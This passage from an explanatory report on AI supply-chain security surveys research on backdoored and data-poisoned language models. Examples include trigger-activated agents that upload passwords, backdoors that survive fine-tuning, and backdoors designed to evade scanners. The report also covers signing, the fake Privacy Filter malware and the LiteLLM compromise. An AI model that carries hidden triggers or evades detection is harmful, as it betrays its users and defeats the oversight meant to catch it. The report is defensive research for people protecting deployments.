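This attack needed about 500,000 documents, far more than the 2025 figure of 250. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. The 2025 figure should therefore not be taken as the number of documents needed for a working attack on an agent. Nobody has established the minimum number needed to produce harmful behaviour in models of the size that companies now use.

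### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in two settings no test is good enough to find every backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company later sells applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

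Their first proof applies to any classifier, but only if the bank can just submit applications and read the decisions. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. To find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most of internet security does, and that the bank has a realistic amount of computing time. Even a bank that had seen some doctored applications could not produce a new one.

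The second proof is more striking but much narrower. The bank has the complete classifier and all the training data. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method requires. To tell these apart from genuine random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features, and a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer. Neither proof covers the large networks behind today's language models, so nobody has proved that a backdoor in the insurer's chatbot could be hidden from someone with the weights.

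Kaneko's paper, from October 2026, shows that poisoned data cannot give an attacker this kind of secrecy. If an attacker can create a working backdoor by training a model on inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same procedure to train a model that recognises the trigger about as accurately. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the poisoned model to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

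The argument does not cover edited weights or rigged random numbers. It also requires the defender to have examples of the trigger already, which the insurer would not have before an attack. After an attack, the victim's logs might contain examples that could help every other user of the same model.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Reese and colleagues compared two ways to find a backdoor without such examples. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works well on small models, but the traces become too faint in large ones. Trigger reconstruction works backward from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor, and was arguably the programme's most successful approach. According to the report from January 2026, however, traditional detection methods are infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

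Microsoft published a way around this in early February. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with their triggers. The scanner collects strings that recur and tests each in front of harmless prompts. It looks for three signs: the model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from the normal answer. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

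The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. A hub with millions of models would need a far larger test before relying on the scanner.

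Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds. The scanner also needs the model files, so the insurer could not use it on a model rented through a supplier's interface.

BAIT, an earlier scanner, does not need the weights and looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model, given the first token of the attacker's output, tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. In Microsoft's tests on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected 77% and Microsoft's own scanner detected 83%. In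 *MetaBackdoor*, BAIT missed the length-triggered backdoors but raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Microsoft's study dealt mainly with fixed triggers rather than semantic ones, which depend on meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct semantic triggers in a study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Their methods relied on knowing what the backdoor did, and worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. Poisoning can also make a model behave badly all the time, for instance by always writing insecure code, in which case there is no trigger to reconstruct.

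An attacker who knows how a scanner works can try to design a backdoor that evades it, though this sometimes gives the backdoor other weaknesses. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a detector that ignores words naturally associated with the attacker's desired answer. Its developers then tested it on a backdoor that made a small model classify any review containing "fabulous magnificent" as positive, and the detector missed it. But other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and a simple input filter could remove the trigger.

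### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can reveal a backdoor as it operates, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple classifier predicted, from activations alone, which inputs would make deliberately backdoored models misbehave. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a triggering input higher than a harmless one, was above 99%. However, the models were built for the experiment, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

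Finding the trigger's traces is also easier than disabling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers taught models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They could use certain activation patterns to separate inputs with the trigger from others almost perfectly. But some of those patterns did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not necessarily have stopped it. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start and used it to find the patterns.

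*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a trusted one. The researchers train the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for any on which their activations differ.

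One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The disagreement was about 200 standard deviations above normal on such prompts and nearly 4 on merely related ones. The smaller rise is useful because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may still test a prompt close to it. The method did less well on a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, perhaps because few natural prompts resemble such a string.

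The researchers measured how high the relevant prompts ranked, so they give no detection or false-alarm rate for whole models. Their prompt pool also included a few topics chosen for being close to the triggers. The method requires the suspect model's weights and a clean model for comparison. Still, it complements Microsoft's scanner, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training examples in the one backdoor of their own that they checked.

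### Fine-tuning and compression

The fine-tuning that the insurer already plans may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on three models for programming agents. Before fine-tuning, a certain comment in the code always made each agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the attack worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for completing tasks, left these figures almost unchanged.

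Cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% is worthwhile, but one success may be enough to steal the keys. The attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before release and adjusted it so that training on ordinary tasks would weaken it less. This raised the success rate after both stages of training from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not need access to the developer's training data.

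Other attempts to remove backdoors have had similar trouble. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoor in a retrieval model, which chooses the documents that an agent reads. The backdoor kept working after the researchers pruned the model, setting the smallest 30% of its weights to zero, and fine-tuned it on clean data. They also planted a second backdoor and trained the model to forget it, hoping that this would remove the original too, but only the second one disappeared. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

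*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack on pre-trained vision models in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Quantization can also activate a backdoor, as in the rounding attacks that Smith and Ingram describe. The insurer should therefore test both the model it downloaded and the exact version it will deploy, after all fine-tuning and compression.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

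Researchers created nearly all the backdoors in these studies, which is a serious objection to spending much money on the threat. Microsoft's test collection contained two backdoored models from Hugging Face, but both had the word "backdoor" in their names. Cesarano and Monperrus open their survey with four real failures, none of which involved a trigger in a model's weights: malicious code in model files, illegal images in a training dataset, the LiteLLM compromise and an unannounced change in GPT-4's behaviour.

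Censorship is the closest thing to a real case in this literature. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether two publicly released Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-7B, behave differently on politically sensitive subjects. For Qwen2.5, their method ranked such prompts well above chance. A model that changes its behaviour on certain subjects fits the formal definition of a backdoor fairly well, but this is not evidence that an outsider attacked the model.

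Some backdoors arise without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts as they would planted triggers. Developers also sometimes insert harmless triggers as fingerprints to identify their own models. A correctly detected backdoor may therefore not be the work of an attacker.

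The lack of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence of safety for backdoored models than for malicious files. A file that opens a reverse shell leaves a traceable connection, whereas a backdoored chatbot that releases a claim may look like it made a mistake. Backdoor attacks have also probably been rare so far, because malicious code in a model file is easier to write and gives the attacker immediate access to the victim's computer. That advantage will shrink if companies adopt safer file formats.

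For now, the insurer would do better to limit what its chatbot can do than to rely on finding every backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because a command must run to cause damage, whatever triggered it. If an employee must approve any email that contains claim data, the chatbot cannot send one unnoticed, even when a hidden trigger activates the backdoor. These checks do not help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a false statement about what a policy covers.

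## Proving who published a model and how it was made

Since the insurer cannot reliably find a backdoor by examining a model, it may prefer to get the model from someone it trusts. To do that, it needs to know whether the file has changed since its release, who released it and how they made it. People often use the word "verified" for any of these, but each requires a different tool.

A hash is a short string calculated from the whole contents of a file. Changing even one byte produces a different string, so a downloaded copy with the same hash as the publisher's is almost certainly identical to it. However, a hash does not show who published the file. An attacker who breaks into the download page can replace both the model and the hash listed there.

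A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who controls only the download page cannot forge the signature. The engineer still has to know whose key it is, and the signature alone does not show how the publisher made the weights.

A publisher can add an attestation to a model, which is a signed statement about how the publisher produced or checked it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the general form: process P produced model X from inputs I, "as attested by identity A". A publisher can also attest to a property of the model, such as a benchmark score. The signature proves that A made the statement, but the statement may be false. CoSAI accepts this and leaves users to decide whose statements to believe,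 and to stop believing a publisher who lies.

A model with a valid signature can contain a backdoor. If an employee poisons the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint March 2026 guidance from cyber security agencies in eight countries, recommends hashes and signatures but warns that they do not reveal changes made before publication.

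### Signing a model, step by step

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) adapts Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to models. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) sets a common format for the signatures. Suppose the developer of the insurer's base model wants to use it.

The developer's software first hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and chat template. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. It then puts the file names and hashes into a single list, called the manifest. CoSAI recommends signing this list instead of each file, because separate signatures would give users more to check and could let the files become inconsistent. It also recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with the model after training but before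 publication.

Next, the software creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to that login. After signing the manifest, the software no longer needs the private key, so the developer does not have to guard it for years. OMS also accepts traditional long-lived keys.

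The software then sends the signature, the certificate and the manifest's hash to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, which the developer publishes with the model. The log cannot stop an intruder in the developer's account from signing a malicious model, but a developer that watches the log will notice a signature it did not make. The idea comes from similar logs of website certificates, which followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates.

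Finally, the insurer's engineer runs a verification command before loading the model. The command checks the signature, certificate and log proof, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Under the instructions from OpenSSF (2025), the engineer must enter the identity of the expected signer, because otherwise the check would show only that somebody had signed the model. If the insurer's contractor later fine-tunes the model, they should sign the new version and link that signature to the original one.

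Signing takes little time. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and configuration files open to later changes. Signing every file would fix that, but it would not have stopped the poisoned chat templates that malspark found, because the same account published both the harmless and the malicious templates and could have signed both.

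### Why a training run is hard to attest

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer could attest about a model's training: the datasets and their versions, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and hashes of the logs and finished files. The developer could also attest to details of the release, such as its file format, any custom code, scan results and the permissions it needs. The developer ties each claim to the model's hash so nobody can attach the claim to a different file.

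A company would then check the claims at a "gate" that admits, blocks or quarantines the model. For example, an unsigned model in a pickle file would stay in quarantine until someone repackaged it or supplied the missing evidence. This would give the insurer a consistent rule and a record of each decision. But the paper is a proposal with a test plan and no results yet, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors could get through.

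Checking whether the claims are true is much harder. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rely on a reproducible build. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), more than 96% of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, allow one. To repeat the training of a large language model, an outsider would need about as much computing power as the developer used, as well as the training data, which large developers usually regard as highly sensitive.

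Even with both, the outsider would probably get slightly different weights. Processors and software differ in how they round numbers, and small differences spread because each training step builds on the previous one. Liu and Tsai found differences even in a much simpler job, running a finished model over a published text to estimate how much the model's weights mattered. They used the text and software release that the publisher had named, yet none of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. A mismatch after a repeated training run could also be evidence of tampering or just of harmless rounding.

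Cryptographers have looked for ways to check training without repeating all of it. In one approach, the developer hands over a transcript of the run, but the checker also needs the entire dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, would keep the data secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2025 that no such system had scaled to large models, because the proofs were too big or took too long to produce. Special hardware can instead sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but the checker then has to trust the hardware.

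As a more modest step, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment to its training data, a short value that ties the developer to that exact data without revealing it. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the data, which would help in a copyright dispute. The commitment alone would not prove that the developer had trained the model on that data and nothing else.

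### Signed originals and unsigned copies

If the insurer downloads a copy that a stranger has compressed, the developer's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything an outsider would need to recreate the compressed file exactly, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the software environment. The stranger could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest stranger could sign a backdoored copy "just as validly".

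But repeating compression takes little compute, so this gap is easier to close than the one in training. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files made from four Qwen models. The information on the model pages was enough to recreate only one. After the researchers supplied two missing details, seven matched on a common type of processor.

One was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The other was whether the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had merged multiplications and additions into single steps. A merged step rounds once instead of twice, which can change the numbers in the compressed file. In a separate test on a recent release of the software, turning off merging produced identical files on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

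An exact match would prove that the stranger had compressed the model honestly. It would not reveal whether someone had designed the original to misbehave after rounding, because honest compression would reproduce that behavior too. The insurer's simplest option is to download the signed original and compress it in-house, so it does not have to trust the stranger.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May an imitation with the same name was trending on Hugging Face, published by an account called Open-OSS. Its copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation. HiddenLayer, the security company that exposed the fake, found one difference in the instructions. They told users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

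The loader first printed fake training output to look genuine. It then called a function whose name suggested a checksum test, which checks that files are intact. Instead, the function turned off a security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could change this command at any time without touching the repository.

On Windows, the command ran in a hidden window and downloaded a second script. This script requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the next download, and started the final program through a scheduled task disguised as an Edge browser update. The program collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without a visible error. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files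 on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

HiddenLayer considers the repository's roughly 244,000 downloads and 667 likes almost certainly inflated. The evidence is clearest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. If attackers can fake this many downloads and likes in a day, high counts are poor evidence that a model comes from the company it appears to come from.

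Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the account anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with almost the same malicious loader on 24 April, one of them under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Hacker News adds that the attackers shared a server with an earlier campaign that spread ValleyRAT, a remote-control program associated with the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns may be linked.

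A signature check would have exposed the fake only to users who required a signature from OpenAI. The attackers could have validly signed the repository as Open-OSS, and it would have passed the check for anyone who believed Open-OSS belonged to OpenAI and entered it as the expected signer. A missing signature would not have looked suspicious either, because most models on Hugging Face are unsigned.

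### Abandoned account names

An attacker can also take over a genuine publisher's name. Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) uses the invented example DentalAI/toothfAIry. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model called toothfAIry. Every program that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry will then receive the new file.

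When an attacker takes over a publisher's old account name, users are least likely to notice if another company has bought the publisher. Suppose DentalAI transfers its models to its buyer. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' software keeps working. If DentalAI then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, those requests go to the attacker's model instead, without any interruption.

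Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the attack worked on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In the platforms' model catalogues, they found models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, they gained access to the environments that ran them, although on Google's platform this was a container with limited reach. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for orphaned models daily and prevents customers from deploying them.

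The insurer can stop this attack by recording the hash of the version it tested and refusing any model with a different hash, whatever its name. The guidance from the eight countries' agencies similarly recommends a registry of approved model versions. A signature may be less reliable if the signer's identity is only a hub account, because whoever takes over an abandoned account name might be able to sign with it too.

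### How many publishers sign, and who checks

There is no good current count of signed models. The usual figure is that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use commit signing, an older method in which publishers sign each change to a repository with their own key. Meiklejohn and colleagues take this figure from studies published in 2023 and 2024, including *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). The figure excludes OMS signatures, which came later. By contrast, CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature.

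There seems to be no published figure for how many users verify these signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that although publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, the companies that run them still have to manually set up the signature check at download.

Signing was optional on PyPI, the Python package index, and in 2016 only about 4% of projects listed a signature. Later studies found many signatures that nobody could verify, some because the public keys were missing. PyPI's maintainers dropped this signing scheme in 2023. Maven Central, a major registry of Java packages, requires signatures.

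A high signing rate can also be misleading. A study of 16.1 million code changes on GitHub, co-written by Ruoti (2026), found that GitHub itself had signed most of the signed changes, without any deliberate action by the developer.

### Should hubs require signatures?

The best argument for requiring signatures is that a missing signature means little until nearly everyone signs. If nearly all models were signed, loading software could refuse unsigned ones by default. Signatures would also make stolen accounts less useful. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model in the owner's name. If signing required a separate login, a stranger could not sign a model with a stolen token alone.

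The opposing view is that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are still changing too quickly, and any workable solution would cost too much. Given the signing times, much of the objection about cost does not hold. Small publishers would probably struggle more with learning the tools and managing identities than with cost, but a hub can do most of that work for them.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub. Publishers uploaded their models as usual, and the hub signed each one under the uploader's account, recorded the signature in Sigstore's log and displayed a "signed" status. Volunteers who publish models would hardly notice the extra step, but some might object to a permanent public record that links their identity to a model.

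This convenience makes the signature weaker evidence. A thief who takes over an account on such a hub would get a valid signature automatically, and an intruder who controlled the hub's login system might be able to sign as anyone. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only if the publisher's identity comes from somewhere other than the hub and users check it. The public log would still contain the forged signature, but the publisher would have to monitor the log to notice it.

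The more serious objection is that a "signed" badge could falsely reassure people, as the "safe" setting did in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues. Criminals could get the badge too. For example, the attackers behind the fake game-cheat pages could have let the hub sign every page.

On balance, hubs should sign every upload automatically, because signing takes publishers almost no effort and records which account uploaded what. Requiring attestations about training would be premature because nobody can yet check them for large models. Small publishers would have to produce documents that users could only take on trust. Hubs could reduce the false assurance by displaying the signer's name instead of a badge. A user who saw "Signed by Open-OSS" would at least have a reason to check whether that account belonged to OpenAI.

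## Listing what a system contains and tracing who uses a flawed model

The insurer can use a signature to check who published a file, but it also needs to know which files its chatbot contains. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a newly reported malicious package or model affects it. Security teams list these components in a bill of materials.

### What goes on the list

A bill of materials for ordinary software lists each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and the other components it needs. The US cyber security agency, CISA, and partners in 13 other countries set out these fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They want the list to be complete enough that a company can rule out a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component is not on it.

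The two widely used file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both list models and datasets. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as a component of type "data". A model's entry can include a model card that describes the training. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that checks AI bills of materials, matches these fields to suggestions from Germany's cyber security agency. CycloneDX lists outside services, such as a hosted model, separately. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0.

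The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 CISA statement that models and their data belong in bills of materials because AI is software. CISA's 2026 list nevertheless adds no fields for AI. It refers readers to a voluntary list with seven groups of fields, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May.

The table fills them in with invented details for the insurer's chatbot. In this example, the insurer also rents a hosted embedding model, which turns each passage of the policy documents into a list of numbers. The chatbot compares these with the numbers for a customer's question to find the most relevant passages.

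| Group of fields | Example entries | What the insurer may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The bill itself | Author, date, format, signature | Whether its tools found every component |
| Whole system | Claims Assistant 2.1; data flows from the website to the model, the claims database and email | What outside services do with the data |
| Models | Base model: publisher, version, hashes, licence. Adapter: contractor, hash, name of the base model. Embedding model: supplier and version label | The hash of the hosted embedding model |
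| Datasets | Fine-tuning data: 8,000 customer conversations, hash, contains personal data | Most of the base model's training data |
| Infrastructure | LiteLLM 1.82.6, PyTorch, link to a hardware list | What the embedding supplier runs |
| Security | Staff approve emails with claim data; link to the publisher's list of known vulnerabilities | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
| Performance | Uptime, response time, results of attack tests | Results against attacks nobody has tried |

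The insurer can list most details of what it built or downloaded, but few about what its suppliers did. CISA asks whoever writes the list to say whether a missing detail is unknown or withheld. A customer can press a supplier for a withheld detail, but an unknown one may no longer exist.

### Changes after the list is written

If the embedding supplier replaces its model without changing the version label, the insurer's bill of materials will still look correct. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to select the old version. They could restore their own earlier prompts and filters, but they had tuned those to a model the supplier no longer offered.

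CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes too often for the usual practice of issuing one bill of materials per release. It suggests that suppliers could provide snapshots through an automated interface. This would help the insurer only if the supplier gave each version of the model its own identifier.

An AI agent can also change its own components. The insurer can list the tools its engineers installed, but that list will miss any skill the agent finds in a public registry and installs during a conversation. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for how much an AI system can decide by itself, but left it out. That field would have warned readers that the agent could pick new tools, but only a log made while the agent runs can show which ones it picked. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every answer with the exact versions of the model, prompt template, search index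 and filters behind it, which they say no mainstream serving software does. A simpler option is for the insurer to let the agent use only tools on an approved list.

Even an up-to-date list may not show which components have to match. The chatbot's index of policy documents works only with the embedding model that produced it. If the supplier updates that model, the chatbot will compare numbers from the new version with numbers from the old one and retrieve less relevant passages, with no error message. Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent of the lockfile for AI systems, which would record these pairings and let software detect a mismatch. But the insurer could not enforce a lockfile on a hosted model unless the supplier agreed to keep the old version available.

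### Models with several parents

A model's lineage is the chain of models it came from, and this chain can branch. Developers make a distilled model by training it to imitate a larger model's answers, so it depends on both the larger model and the training examples. They make a merged model by combining the weights of several models, and it can inherit problems from any of them.

Most ordinary programs combine many packages, so Cesarano and Monperrus oversimplify when they say that each software product, unlike a merged model, has a single parent. The packages remain separate inside a program, though, so an engineer can usually find a bad one, replace it and rebuild the program. Nobody can remove one parent from a merged model this way. Retraining without the bad parent produces a new model that the company has to test from the beginning. Because training cannot be repeated exactly, the notes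 made at the time are the only authoritative account of how the old model was made.

Inherited behaviour is also harder to search for than inherited code. A scanner can look for a known package in a program by its name or hash. A distilled model may inherit flawed behaviour from its teacher model without containing any of the teacher's files, and even light fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights. Unless the developer recorded which models it was derived from, an outsider may have no practical way to find out.

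### The LiteLLM compromise

Packages are easier to trace, and the March 2026 attack on the gateway library LiteLLM illustrates how well this works. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give the company's explanation of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*.

LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions, ran a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM had not restricted the pipeline to a specific version of it, so the pipeline ran the malicious one. All steps of the pipeline shared an environment that held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read the passwords, and the attackers obtained them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy.

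On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In the first, the malicious code was in the gateway component and ran only when a program loaded that component. The second added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the code collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also tried to install a persistent backdoor on every machine in the victim's cluster.

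A mistake in the attackers' file exposed the attack. The file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, crashed. LiteLLM was on that computer because a plugin for the code editor Cursor indirectly depended on it. A bill of materials for the company's product would not normally cover the plugins in an engineer's editor, although they can often read the same passwords.

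PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or 46 minutes, according to FutureSearch. FutureSearch found in PyPI's logs that people and automated systems downloaded them 46,996 times in that period. One company's build system can download a package many times, so this figure is not a count of victims. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* also examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM. About 88% were exposed, including 1,671 that did not pin a version, and the other 283 were protected. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it used pinned versions.

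OSV's public advisory for the attack, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists the package's name and the two bad versions in a form that software can read, so a company with a current bill of materials can check for them automatically. The insurer would not have had to do anything, because it had version 1.82.6. A company that had installed either bad version would have had to replace every password and key on the affected machines, because removing the package does not undo the theft.

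The attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded the packages directly. Neither version had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, which anyone who compared the packages with the releases there could have noticed. The investigators' accounts do not support Cesarano and Monperrus's description of the attack as a case of a legitimate build system signing malicious code.

The description does fit a second attack. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October 2026, after months of tighter security, its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Checking for a valid signature from the right company would not have protected users. Datadog Security Labs places the March attack in a wider campaign that had already compromised Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx. The packages were genuine and came from their usual publishers, so advice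 to avoid lookalikes would not have helped either.

### Where 16,977 flagged models went

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) gave the first comparable picture for models. It traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name, and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from it and web applications, called Spaces, that mention it.

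| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests, which appears in 350 repositories and poses little danger to customers. The next is a sentiment classifier published by the user lxyuan and downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The model appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and five of the repositories also publish container images containing it. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which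 had moved to the safetensors format.

These totals probably leave out some uses and derivatives. The search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running, and it could find a derivative only if the uploader had named the parent. The totals probably also count some files that name a model but that nobody uses to load it, which could include documentation and abandoned projects.

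Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programmers use the flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and converted each into a graph that shows how the model's name travels through the program. An algorithm looked for structures that recur across many graphs. It found 809 patterns, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four types:

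- The program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
- It first stores the name in a variable.
- It passes the name through a function that the programmer wrote.
- It uses the model only if some condition holds.

In the patterns found, conditions only determined which model to load or whether a copy was already on the computer. No pattern checked the model's origin or integrity, although a condition could do so, for example by comparing the file's hash with an approved one.

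That result is believable, but the method could have missed some checks. The algorithm returns the most common structures, so a precaution that few programmers take would not appear. The researchers also removed most fixed text from the graphs before the search, which would have included the identifier a careful programmer adds to a download command to get one exact version. And some companies check models before they reach the program, for instance by keeping approved copies on an internal server.

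### What a flag means

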